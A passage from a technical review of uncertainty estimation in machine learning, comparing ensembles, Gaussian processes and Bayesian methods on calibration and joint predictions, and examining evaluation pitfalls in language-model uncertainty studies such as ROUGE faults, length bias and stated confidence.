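The ensemble had the best accuracy and NLL on the brain recordings, and the sigma point process had the best NLL and calibration on the proteins. But the protein ensemble was a weak baseline. Its mean absolute error was 5.53, so its root mean squared error, which can't be smaller, was at least that. The short dropout run in the UCI comparison had a root mean squared error of 4.36 on the same table. The two studies used different splits, but with about 9,000 test rows, chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The protein result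 therefore doesn't show that sigma point processes are better than a well-trained ensemble.

The claim that ensembles are more robust to shift also needs qualification. Van der Lende and colleagues corrupted the inputs, for example by adding noise or deleting values. On the protein data, the ensemble's calibration error stayed near 0.11, while the sigma point process's error rose but remained lower at most levels of corruption. On the brain recordings, the sigma point process lost accuracy faster than the ensemble under strong corruption, and its calibration became more variable.

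Deeper models did better on the brain recordings. On the protein data, however, adding layers tended to worsen the sigma point process's NLL, so an ordinary sparse GP could be a strong competitor.

### Data size, dimension and type of input

Which model is practical often depends on the number of data points. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) notes that the computation required for exact inference limits the use of GPs on large libraries of molecules, and describes ensembles as a strong practical baseline across molecular datasets.

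A standard GP also assumes that all measurements are equally noisy, but some laboratory measurements are much less precise than others. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a paper about a commercial platform for materials research, calls GPs the standard choice for Bayesian optimisation but lists sensitivity to uneven noise as a disadvantage compared with random forests, which average many decision trees.

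For simulations of atoms, a GP has an advantage that calibration scores don't measure. Researchers often feed predicted energies into a further calculation and need the uncertainty of the final result. If the predictions $y$ are jointly Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the calculation multiplies them by a fixed matrix $A$, then

$$Ay \sim \mathcal{N}(A\mu,\; A\Sigma A^\top).$$

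The result is exact and requires no sampling, which is partly why *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) uses GPs. The paper corrects their uncertainties with conformal methods, which use errors on held-out data to set the size of prediction intervals. It says comparable guarantees are hard to obtain for uncertainty methods designed for neural networks. However, basic conformal prediction also works for networks, because it guarantees average coverage for any model when the held-out and new data come from the same source.

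These general assessments carry less weight than tests of tuned models on the same data. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) observes that few studies had evaluated uncertainty methods under realistic shifts in materials data. Such shifts are common because chemists usually want predictions for compounds unlike those they have measured.

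Pre-trained models are a newer alternative on small tables. Li and colleagues cite Müller and colleagues (2023) on surrogates that learn in context. These networks train in advance on many other datasets, then take the new data as part of their input and predict without further training. They therefore share some of the GP's practical advantages. A fair comparison would need a well-tuned GP and test tables that were not in the network's training data.

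## Does a calibrated model know what it does not know?

Most of the scores so far are computed on each prediction separately, so they don't separate noise from ignorance. Suppose two forecasters both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. The first believes the coin is fair, and the second believes it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. On any single toss, both get a Brier score of 0.25 and an NLL of 0.693. But the first gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/1,024, while the second gives it 1/2.

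A marginal prediction gives the probabilities of one outcome at one input. A joint prediction gives the probabilities of several outcomes together. For a model that averages $M$ networks, the joint probability of the labels $y_1,\dots,y_\tau$ at the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_\tau$ is

$$\hat p(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}p_m(y_t\mid x_t).$$

If the networks all agree, the joint prediction is the product of the marginal predictions. If they disagree, seeing one label can indicate which networks are more likely to be right, which changes the prediction for the other labels. Joint predictions therefore contain information about what a model could still learn.

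Marginal predictions can leave out information that affects decisions. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) consider someone who wants as many heads as possible and can toss either a fair coin or a coin that is equally likely to have heads on both sides or tails on both sides. The best plan is to toss the second coin once, keep using it if it lands heads, and switch to the fair coin otherwise. Over ten tosses, this gives 7.25 heads on average, compared with 5 for the fair coin alone. Both coins have a 50% marginal probability of heads on every toss, so the marginal predictions give no reason to prefer this plan.

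### Measuring predictive correlations

*Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, Sun and Grosse, 2020) studied joint prediction in regression, where a model's uncertainty about the function's values at two inputs can be correlated. One of the two metrics it proposed, the metacorrelation, is the correlation between a model's estimates of these correlations and the true correlations, so it requires artificial data from a known distribution.

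The cross-normalized log-likelihood also works on real data. It replaces a model's means and standard deviations with those of a reference model, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$, and keeps only its correlation matrix $C$:

$$\mathrm{XLL}=\log\mathcal N\bigl(y\mid\mu_{\text{ref}},\,D\,C\,D\bigr),\qquad D=\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_{\text{ref}}).$$

Wang and colleagues found that the ordinary joint likelihood of a random batch was not very informative about correlations, because it depended almost entirely on the marginal predictions and randomly chosen points were nearly uncorrelated. They therefore computed XLL on batches of five points that a reference model predicted to be strongly correlated, with each model serving as the reference in turn.

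They also tested the models on transductive active learning, in which the algorithm is given the test inputs and selects the labels that are most informative about them. On artificial data, success at this task had a correlation of 0.76 with the metacorrelation. Success at ordinary active learning, which selects labels where the variance is highest, showed no relationship to the accuracy of the variances, so ordinary active learning is a poor benchmark for them.

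On eight UCI datasets, the models' average XLL ranks, from 0 (best) to 6 (worst), were:

| Model | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Bayesian network, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1.82 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.91 |
| Gaussian process (GP) | 2.02 |
| Bayesian network with a GP prior over functions | 2.28 |
| Variational network, correlated weights | 3.88 |
| Variational network, independent weights | 4.36 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.73 |

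The top three models are close and their order varies by dataset, but the top four are well ahead of the other three. Dropout came last despite a good marginal likelihood. The active-learning results were similar whether a GP or a Bayesian network made the final predictions.

### The Neural Testbed

Osband and colleagues tested joint predictions in classification. They used random neural networks to generate two-class problems with two inputs and between 1 and 1,000 training points. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could compute each model's excess loss (its NLL minus that of the true distribution) for one label and for ten labels together.

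| Method | ECE | Excess loss, one label | Excess loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational network | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

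No method was significantly better than a tuned single network on one label. On ten labels, the ensemble with prior functions had a 26% lower loss than the single network. Each member of the ensemble adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trained one, which keeps the members different where data are scarce. This ensemble also had the highest ECE in the table, so it would have ranked last by calibration.

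The team then used the models to choose among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards, over 50,000 steps. At each step, the algorithm sampled one function from the model and took the action with the highest reward under that function. Total reward was strongly related to the loss on ten labels but not significantly related to the loss on one. The team left out stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo because it was too slow. Choosing actions by sampling functions favours models whose samples differ, so the link between reward and the ten-label loss may be weaker for other ways of choosing actions.

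The results were similar when the team changed the activation function or width of the networks that generated the data. Later work with the same testbed found a similar pattern. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) describes the epinet, a small addition to an ordinary network that improved joint predictions with less computation than the other methods. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) again found that the quality of joint predictions was closely related to success in decision problems.

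Deep ensembles did well in the regression study but no better than a single network here. One possible reason is that the joint loss depends on the size of a model's uncertainty, which XLL ignores. An ensemble whose members differ in the right pattern but by too little would do well only on XLL. The testbed also includes much smaller training sets, where prior functions helped most. The two inputs and scarce data may explain why random batches were informative here but not for Wang and colleagues.

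### Is calibration error wrong for models with epistemic uncertainty?

Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, argues that calibration error can reject a good model and accept a bad one. His example is a model with an unknown mean $\theta$:

$$\theta\sim\mathcal N(0,1),\qquad y_i\sim\mathcal N(\theta,1).$$

The marginal prediction for each $y_i$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, so the model gives a 50% chance of a value below zero. If the true $\theta$ is 0.5, only 31% of values fall below zero, and collecting more data does not change this. The calibration error is therefore not zero, even though the model gave $\theta = 0.5$ a high probability. If every $y_i$ instead came independently from the marginal Gaussian, the calibration error would be zero, but no value of $\theta$ describes such data.

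Gopal proposes posterior predictive checks instead:

1. Pick one member of the ensemble at random, or one fixed dropout pattern.
2. Simulate labels for the whole test set from that network.
3. Compute the ECE of the averaged predictions on these labels.
4. Repeat many times, and check whether the real ECE lies within the simulated range.

The mathematics in the example is correct, but the effect shrinks as training data accumulate. After 99 observations, the standard deviation of $\theta$ is 0.1. If the truth is again half a standard deviation from the mean, 48% of new values fall below the predicted median, 2 percentage points less than the expected 50%. The objection therefore matters mainly when epistemic uncertainty is large compared with the noise.

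The proposed check is also easy to pass. In the main experiments, a model fails only if the real value falls outside the range of simulated values. With 1,000 simulations, a correct model would fail about once in 500 tests, so the check is likely to detect only severe errors. A vague model can pass regardless of the data. For example, a two-class model could give every answer a confidence of 0.5 and assign equal probability to every overall accuracy from 0 to 1. Its simulated ECE would range from 0 to 0.5, which covers every possible result.

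Gopal therefore prefers the model with the narrowest simulated range among those that pass. In a regression experiment with a gap in the training data, an ensemble and dropout both passed inside the gap, but dropout's range was more than three times as wide as the ensemble's.

Gopal also rechecked the CIFAR-10 ensembles and dropout networks that Ovadia and colleagues had trained. With one type of blur, ECE rose with severity but stayed within the simulated range, and he concludes that the models could account for the shift. They could not account for some kinds of noise. A model that passes this test can still mislead a doctor if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time. Gopal accepts that low calibration error can still be a goal. He shows that ECE can't verify a model's epistemic uncertainty, but he doesn't show that miscalibrated probabilities are safe to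 use.

### Gaps between clusters of data

A Bayesian method can also score well without approximating its posterior accurately. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) examined predictions between two clusters of training data, where a model should usually be less certain than at the clusters.

They proved that networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units can't always represent this. With dropout on the hidden units, the input weights are fixed and the output weights $w_i$ vary independently, so the variance of the output is

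$$\mathbb V[f(x)]=\sum_i \mathbb V[w_i]\,\max(0,a_i(x))^2+\mathbb V[b],$$

where $b$ is the output bias and each $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Every term is convex (its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points), and so is the sum. The variance between two points therefore can't exceed the larger of the variances at those points.

For variational networks with independent Gaussian weights, the variance at a point between two others can't exceed the sum of the variances at those two points. This bound applies on certain lines, such as those through the origin, when the middle point is closer to the origin than either end. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at a cluster of data at each end, it can reach at most 0.1 between them with dropout and 0.14 with a variational network. Better training or a different prior can't remove these limits.

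To check whether the exact posterior has the same defect, Foong and colleagues ran exact inference in the infinitely wide network, which is a GP, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a network with 50 hidden units. The two gave almost indistinguishable results, and both were much less certain between the clusters than the approximation was. The defect therefore comes from the approximation, not the Bayesian model.

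Networks with two hidden layers can represent any continuous mean and variance, but training did not find suitable ones. In some places between the clusters, the networks' standard deviations were about a tenth of the Gaussian process's. Even when a network started from a good solution, further training removed the extra uncertainty in the gap.

They then tested active learning on the Naval dataset, starting with five labelled rows and adding the 50 rows for which each model's predictions were most uncertain. The table gives the root mean squared error on normalised data.

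| Model | One hidden layer: active / random choice | Four hidden layers: active / random choice |
|---|---|---|
| GP | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.16 |
| Variational network | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 / 0.22 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

The variational network with one hidden layer chose no rows from the clusters nearest the centre of the data, and it did much worse than it did with randomly chosen rows. Wang and colleagues found no benefit from active learning on Naval, but they began with about 2,400 labelled rows.

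Test likelihood may not reveal whether a model fails to be less certain where data are scarce. Following an earlier paper by Yao and colleagues, Lorsung (2021) points out in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* that test likelihood measures how well the predictions fit the variation in the outcomes. A model can fit that variation without being less certain in regions with little data.

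### What an accurate posterior looks like

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10. They computed every step on the full training set, because the usual small batches bias the samples. The run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data, so it is useful as a reference but not as a practical method.

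The table compares other methods with this reference. Agreement is the share of clean test images on which a method predicts the same class as HMC. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so a lower value means the method is closer to HMC. The first row compares separate HMC runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted images |
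|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Variational network | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |

SGLD and SGHMC are sampling methods that use small batches and need less computation than HMC. On clean images, HMC had higher accuracy and likelihood than the single network, the ensemble and the variational network. Deep ensembles, which many researchers consider non-Bayesian, were closer to the HMC reference than the variational network.

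The methods ranked differently on calibration. Deep ensembles and the variational network were the best calibrated, but SGLD and another sampling method matched HMC's calibration curve more closely. A good calibration score therefore wasn't evidence of an accurate posterior.

On corrupted images, HMC was no more accurate than a single network and much less accurate than the ensemble. Cyclical SGHMC was closer to HMC than SGLD was, but less accurate than SGLD on these images. HMC was slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.853 when those images were house numbers. Being better at detecting unfamiliar images evidently does not make a model better at classifying corrupted ones.

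If the HMC samples are accurate, the weakness under corruption comes from the model and its prior, so better approximations of the posterior won't fix it. But nobody can prove that the sampler covered the whole posterior. Separate runs gave consistent predictions for about 91% of the class probabilities but disagreed about some of the weights. The experiments also left out data augmentation, which would probably have made the competing methods more accurate.

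### Learning epistemic uncertainty from a loss

Evidential networks output a distribution over class probabilities without sampling. A wider distribution represents more epistemic uncertainty. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that common training losses do not reward a width that accurately represents this uncertainty.

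Suppose a model outputs a distribution $Q$ over the probability $\theta$ of heads, and $y$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The average squared loss is

$$\mathbb E_{Q}\bigl[(\theta-y)^2\bigr]=(\bar\theta-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}_Q(\theta),$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the mean of $Q$. Any spread adds to the loss, so the best output is a single value of $\theta$ with complete certainty, whether the model has seen ten tosses or a million. Bengs and colleagues proved this for every convex loss, including the NLL.

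Evidential methods therefore add a term that rewards spread, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Bengs and colleagues proved that the estimated uncertainty stays at zero if $\lambda$ is too small, and that it never disappears, even with unlimited data, if $\lambda$ is too large. The proofs do not settle whether some value in between might work.

In their simulation, the right value of $\lambda$ seems to depend on the coin. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and 100,000 tosses, the entropy of the output was about 2.7 bits both for a fair coin and for one that lands heads 5% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian posterior with a uniform prior would have about the same entropy for the fair coin, but only about 1.5 bits for the biased one. A setting that is right for the fair coin therefore overstates the uncertainty about the biased one.

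These methods can still be useful for other purposes. On ImageNet, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* found that two evidential methods were considerably better than a plain network at separating their errors from their correct predictions, as measured by AUROC. The advantage disappeared on a score that also counted accuracy, because the evidential methods were less accurate.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated in practice?

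The entropy formula divides total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, but the two parts may carry nearly the same information. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* applied the formula to 12 methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between the parts. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but by the paper's estimate this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

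Two separate estimators did better. The estimates from a detector based on distance in feature space and the uncertainty of a plain network had a correlation of only 0.15. The detector's estimates were also unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, as epistemic estimates should be. However, the detector was trained, following its developers' procedure, on the same corruptions used in the test, and its advantage at detecting them disappeared at the next severity level.

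Other studies also found aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty hard to separate. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested the entropy formula and a method that predicts Gaussian noise on the logits, and neither separated the two. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that epistemic estimates can vanish as networks grow, which leaves total uncertainty almost equal to the aleatoric part.

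*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports more success with a model that learns its epistemic and aleatoric estimates in different ways. The epistemic estimate, the variance of an ensemble, was related to errors, while the aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. But the aleatoric estimate matched human disagreement only on datasets that supplied labels for it.

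It is also unclear what a good epistemic estimate should predict. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared methods on OOD detection, active learning and regret, which is the part of the error on a given input that a better model could remove. The best method depended on the test. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* provides 13 partly artificial datasets with known posteriors, which allow more direct checks.

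### Does fidelity to a posterior matter?

Some researchers would judge uncertainty only by the decisions it supports. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) derives the relevant uncertainty from a final decision and its loss. *Position* argues that a system that needs to abstain from doubtful answers can use whichever estimator does that best, without labelling the estimator's output aleatoric or epistemic. Osband and colleagues likewise compare methods by their predictions, whether or not the methods are Bayesian.

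The HMC results partly support this view, because the ensemble, the variational network and the sampling methods that need less compute all classified corrupted images more accurately than HMC did. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) accepts that the source of uncertainty may not matter when someone is forced to make a single choice. For example, someone who must bet on one coin toss only needs to know that the probability of heads is 50%.

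The source of the uncertainty does matter when a decision-maker can gather information before choosing or must make many related choices, as in the game with ten tosses. Even then, good joint predictions are enough, and a method can produce them without an accurate posterior over its weights.

An accurate posterior can still help show why a method failed. On the Naval dataset, for example, the infinitely wide version of the variational network did well with exact inference, so the approximation probably caused the network's high error.

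## Do the same errors affect studies of language models?

Studies of language models repeat the errors of image and regression studies, including weak baselines and scores that make results look better. Researchers also have a new problem. They must decide whether a written answer is correct before they can evaluate its uncertainty, and how they decide can change which method ranks first.

Most of these studies use question answering. A model writes an answer, and a method gives that answer an uncertainty score. The researchers then compute an AUROC, which here is the chance that a correct answer has lower uncertainty than a wrong one.

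### How methods estimate uncertainty in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ is the product

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The main families of estimate are:

- Sequence probability uses this product directly. Perplexity is a version that averages over the tokens, so that long answers don't automatically look less certain.
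- Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the answer.
- Agreement methods sample several answers to the same question and compare them.
- Stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes when asked how sure it is. In a related method, P(True), the model reads its own answer, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "True".
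- Probes are small models, usually linear, that researchers train on a network's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct.

Comparing samples is harder than comparing class labels because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital is Paris" three times. The entropy over these wordings is 1.09. If it had answered "Paris" five times and "Lyon" five times, the entropy would be only 0.69, although the model would be much more uncertain about the city.

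Semantic entropy fixes this by grouping answers that mean the same thing, usually with a separate model that checks whether one sentence implies another. It then computes the entropy over the groups, which is 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

### The choice of correctness measure

An image classifier's prediction is correct if it matches the label, but a written answer can be correct without matching the reference answer. Many studies use ROUGE or BLEU, which measure how many words or word sequences the answer shares with the reference, and count the answer as correct if its score exceeds a cutoff such as 0.5. Other studies use another language model to judge whether the answer is correct.

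Scoring by word overlap can mark correct answers as wrong. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", one of the answer's six words matches, so precision is 1/6 and recall is 1. The usual ROUGE score is then $2 \times \tfrac16 / (\tfrac16+1) = 0.29$, below the cutoff.

In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found a worse fault in a widely used implementation of ROUGE-2 and BLEU. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of words, and BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four. The code returns zero if either text has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2 or four for BLEU. Most reference answers in the datasets they examined have only one or two words, so even an exact match can count as wrong.

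They then ranked uncertainty methods on question-answering datasets under different correctness measures. The rankings from judges differed from those from most versions of ROUGE. To see how far a researcher could exploit this, they looked for the measure and cutoff that most favoured each method. The table shows how often each method ranked in the top three under an average over several judges and under its most favourable measure.

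| Method | Average of judges | Most favourable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Probability of the least likely token | 13% | 50% |
| Sequence probability | 38% | 69% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56% | 67% |

With a measure that favours it, the result for the method that uses the probability of the least likely token rises from 13% to 50%, close to the 56% that the best method achieves with the judges. The percentages seem to come from fewer than 20 combinations of model and dataset, so small differences between them mean little. Judges make mistakes too, so their average is only a reference point.

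### Length affects both scores

Random mistakes in the correctness labels do limited harm. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $p$, whatever the answer, and correct and wrong answers are equally common. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the measured AUROC is then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\mathrm{AUROC}+p.$$

With 10% of the labels wrong, AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. The gap shrinks but the order stays the same.

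Mistakes in the correctness measure that depend on the answer can reverse the ranking of uncertainty methods. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that AUROC is biased when the same factor influences both the uncertainty score and these mistakes. Length is one such factor. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.9 and a six-token answer has 0.53. The longer answer also has a lower ROUGE score, as in the Paris example. When that low score causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, sequence probability gets credit for detecting an error.

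Suppose, for example, that half the answers are short and half are long, and that 60% of each are correct. Length then predicts errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the correctness measure wrongly rejects a third of the correct long answers. Only 40% of the long answers then count as correct, compared with 60% of the short ones, and the AUROC of length rises to 0.6.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness measures, four models and four datasets. Answer length alone was competitive with the established methods under measures based on word overlap or text similarity, but it came last under language-model judges. They also had four people label each of 450 answers, and the judges agreed with these labels more closely than the other measures did. A version of ROUGE that uses only recall does not penalize long answers, but a model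 can score well on it by listing several answers, one of which is right.

Answer length can still be informative when judges grade the answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it ranked among the top three methods 31% of the time even when they averaged the judges' verdicts, more often than perplexity or ordinary semantic entropy. Models may write longer answers to questions they can't answer correctly. Every comparison should therefore include answer length as a baseline, since a method that can't beat it adds nothing useful.

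### Proposed remedies

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately with several judges that differ in model and instructions, then averaging the results. With a single judge, the AUROC had a standard deviation of up to 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Averaging over four judges halved this, and using more than about ten brought little further improvement. All the judging cost about $40.

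The standard deviation halved because their calculation drew judges at random from a fixed pool, and averaging four independent draws always halves it. Averaging also does not remove any bias that all the judges share. Santilli and colleagues also warn that when one model is both the judge and the source of the uncertainty score, its errors may be correlated with the score.

Another remedy is to use tasks that a program can check. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with automatic tests, and writing tasks with rules such as a required sentence structure. On the writing tasks, most judges failed to reproduce the ranking from the exact checks, because a valid text can differ completely in meaning from the reference. Only the largest judges came close, and they needed instructions adapted to the task. The agreement between judges and people on short factual questions therefore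 doesn't extend to every task.

They also propose tests that don't require judging answers. One checks whether uncertainty is higher for questions that have no answer, and another checks whether it rises as more words in a passage are out of order.

The researchers combine the results using the Elo rating from chess. Each experiment is a game between two methods, and the one with the higher score wins. A method rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of beating it. Elo can combine studies that tested different sets of methods, but it counts a win by 0.001 as much as a win by 0.2. The ratings also depend on which tasks the researchers include.

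No method was best on every task by this rating, and simple methods were often competitive, especially outside question answering. Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length is harmful in nearly every setting. A clear exception in their results is semantic entropy on question answering, where the adjustment raised its share of top-three places from 13% to 56%.

### Simple baselines against complex methods

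The simplest baseline, sequence probability, needs no extra samples. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared it with stated confidence and CoCoA, a hybrid that multiplies a sequence-probability score by the disagreement among ten further samples. The study used a three-billion-parameter Llama model on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), questions about a passage (SQuAD), trivia (TriviaQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

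| Dataset | Stated confidence | Sequence probability | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.646 / 0.183 | 0.673 / 0.203 | 0.687 / 0.160 |
| SQuAD | 0.573 / 0.124 | 0.836 / 0.122 | 0.844 / 0.062 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 / 0.309 | 0.841 / 0.147 | 0.841 / 0.167 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 / 0.335 | 0.838 / 0.104 | 0.786 / 0.081 |

Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall. But using its ten samples raised AUROC by at most 0.014, which is within sampling noise for 500 questions or fewer, and lowered it by 0.052 on mathematics. The comparison with stated confidence is less exact because the prompts produced different answers. On TriviaQA, 50% of the answers with stated confidence were correct, compared with 61% for the other two methods, and AUROC can't fairly compare scores for different sets of mistakes.

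CoCoA's lower ECE is also weak evidence. Sequence probability and CoCoA produce scores on arbitrary scales, so the researchers rescaled each set from 0 to 1, with the most certain answer at 1 and the 98th percentile of uncertainty at 0. Nothing in this procedure connects the scores to accuracy. Using the 90th percentile instead would lower nearly every confidence and change the ECE. A fairer test would fit a correction for each method on separate labelled questions, as temperature scaling does for classifiers.

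The same problem affects a larger benchmark. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, ranked 16 methods that score answers written without explicit reasoning, using the average of seven measures. Deg and EigV, which measure how similar the sampled answers are to one another, came first, and sequence probability was next. But three of the seven measures depend on the scale of the scores. For the smallest Qwen3 model on TriviaQA, the results include:

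| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.739 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.662 | 0.591 |
| Deg | 0.699 | 0.503 | 0.453 |
| Ecc, another agreement method | 0.366 | 0.406 | 0.332 |

Deg and semantic entropy separate correct from wrong answers equally well, so Deg's advantage here comes only from the scale of its scores. Ecc has the best ECE and Brier score of all 16 methods, although its AUROC is worse than chance. A constant confidence of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, better than every method tested. An average over such measures is therefore weak evidence of which method contains the most useful information.

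The evidence that linear probes improve on sequence probability is stronger, but they need labelled answers. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) trained probes on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions and tested them on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Compared with the probability of the chosen option, the probes raised the score from 0.650 to 0.829 for Qwen3-8B, but by at most 0.03 for three other models.

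They also proposed a Bayesian method that models how each layer's activations depend on the previous layer's. Its best version beat a linear model on the raw activations by less than 0.001 on every network. Most of the benefit therefore came from the activations and the labels rather than the Bayesian model. DDU similarly showed that good features explained most of the success of more elaborate image methods.

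### Where sampling helps, and what it costs

On TriviaQA, Dakhmouche and colleagues' probe had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy. However, semantic entropy requires no labels, so it suits tasks that have none.

Another label-free method gains more from the samples. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, proceed as follows:

1. Generate the model's main answer and eight more samples.
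2. Group the answers by meaning.
3. Turn the groups into a multiple-choice question, with "None of the above" as an extra option.
4. Give this question to the same model, and use the probability of the option with the main answer as the confidence.

Across seven models, the AUROC on TriviaQA was between 0.92 and 0.94, compared with 0.74 to 0.89 for P(True), which uses no samples. On a dataset of real search questions, it was 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.61 to 0.80 for P(True). This improvement depended on grouping the samples. For the largest Qwen2.5 model tested, listing every sample as a separate option gave an AUROC of 0.874 on TriviaQA, lower than the 0.890 without any sampling, probably because options with the same meaning split the probability between them.

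The method also had better Brier scores than raw sequence probability. But sequence probability is the chance of one exact wording, so it needs a correction before it can be read as the chance that the answer is right. Cao and colleagues applied no such correction to any method. On the search questions, the Brier scores of sequence probability ranged from 0.25 to 0.35, about the same as or worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get.

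Drawing eight additional samples means generating nine answers instead of one, which takes little computation for a short fact but a lot for a long report. Cao and colleagues found that two extra samples already gave competitive results, whereas some other methods needed up to sixteen. Sequence probability and token entropy use numbers that the model has already computed, and a probe adds almost no computation once trained. But many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities or activations, which leaves their users with sampling and stated confidence.

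### Can a model state its own confidence?

Stated confidence is the easiest estimate to obtain and understand, but it was severely overconfident in the tests by Hobelsberger and colleagues. On school mathematics, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but only 65% of its answers were correct. Subtracting 34 points from every confidence score would remove most of this gap but leave the AUROC at 0.548, so the scores would still barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

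Asking five times worked better. The researchers added up the confidences $C_i$ of the answers that agreed with the majority and divided by the total:

$$\hat C=\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{majority}} C_i}{\sum_{i} C_i}.$$

This raised the AUROC on mathematics to between 0.74 and 0.78. However, if the stated confidence is about 99% every time, $\hat C$ is just the share of answers that agree. The improvement probably came from the agreement among samples, so an agreement score without the stated numbers might have done as well. The average confidence also fell to 47%, far below the accuracy of 75% to 78%, so the method made the model underconfident instead of overconfident.

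Larger models seem to be better at ranking their answers by confidence. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Why Don't You Know?* with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 if rejecting uncertain answers works no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 if it rejects every wrong answer before any correct one. On questions with one correct answer, the ratio for stated confidence was 0.855 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 0.437 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.427 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

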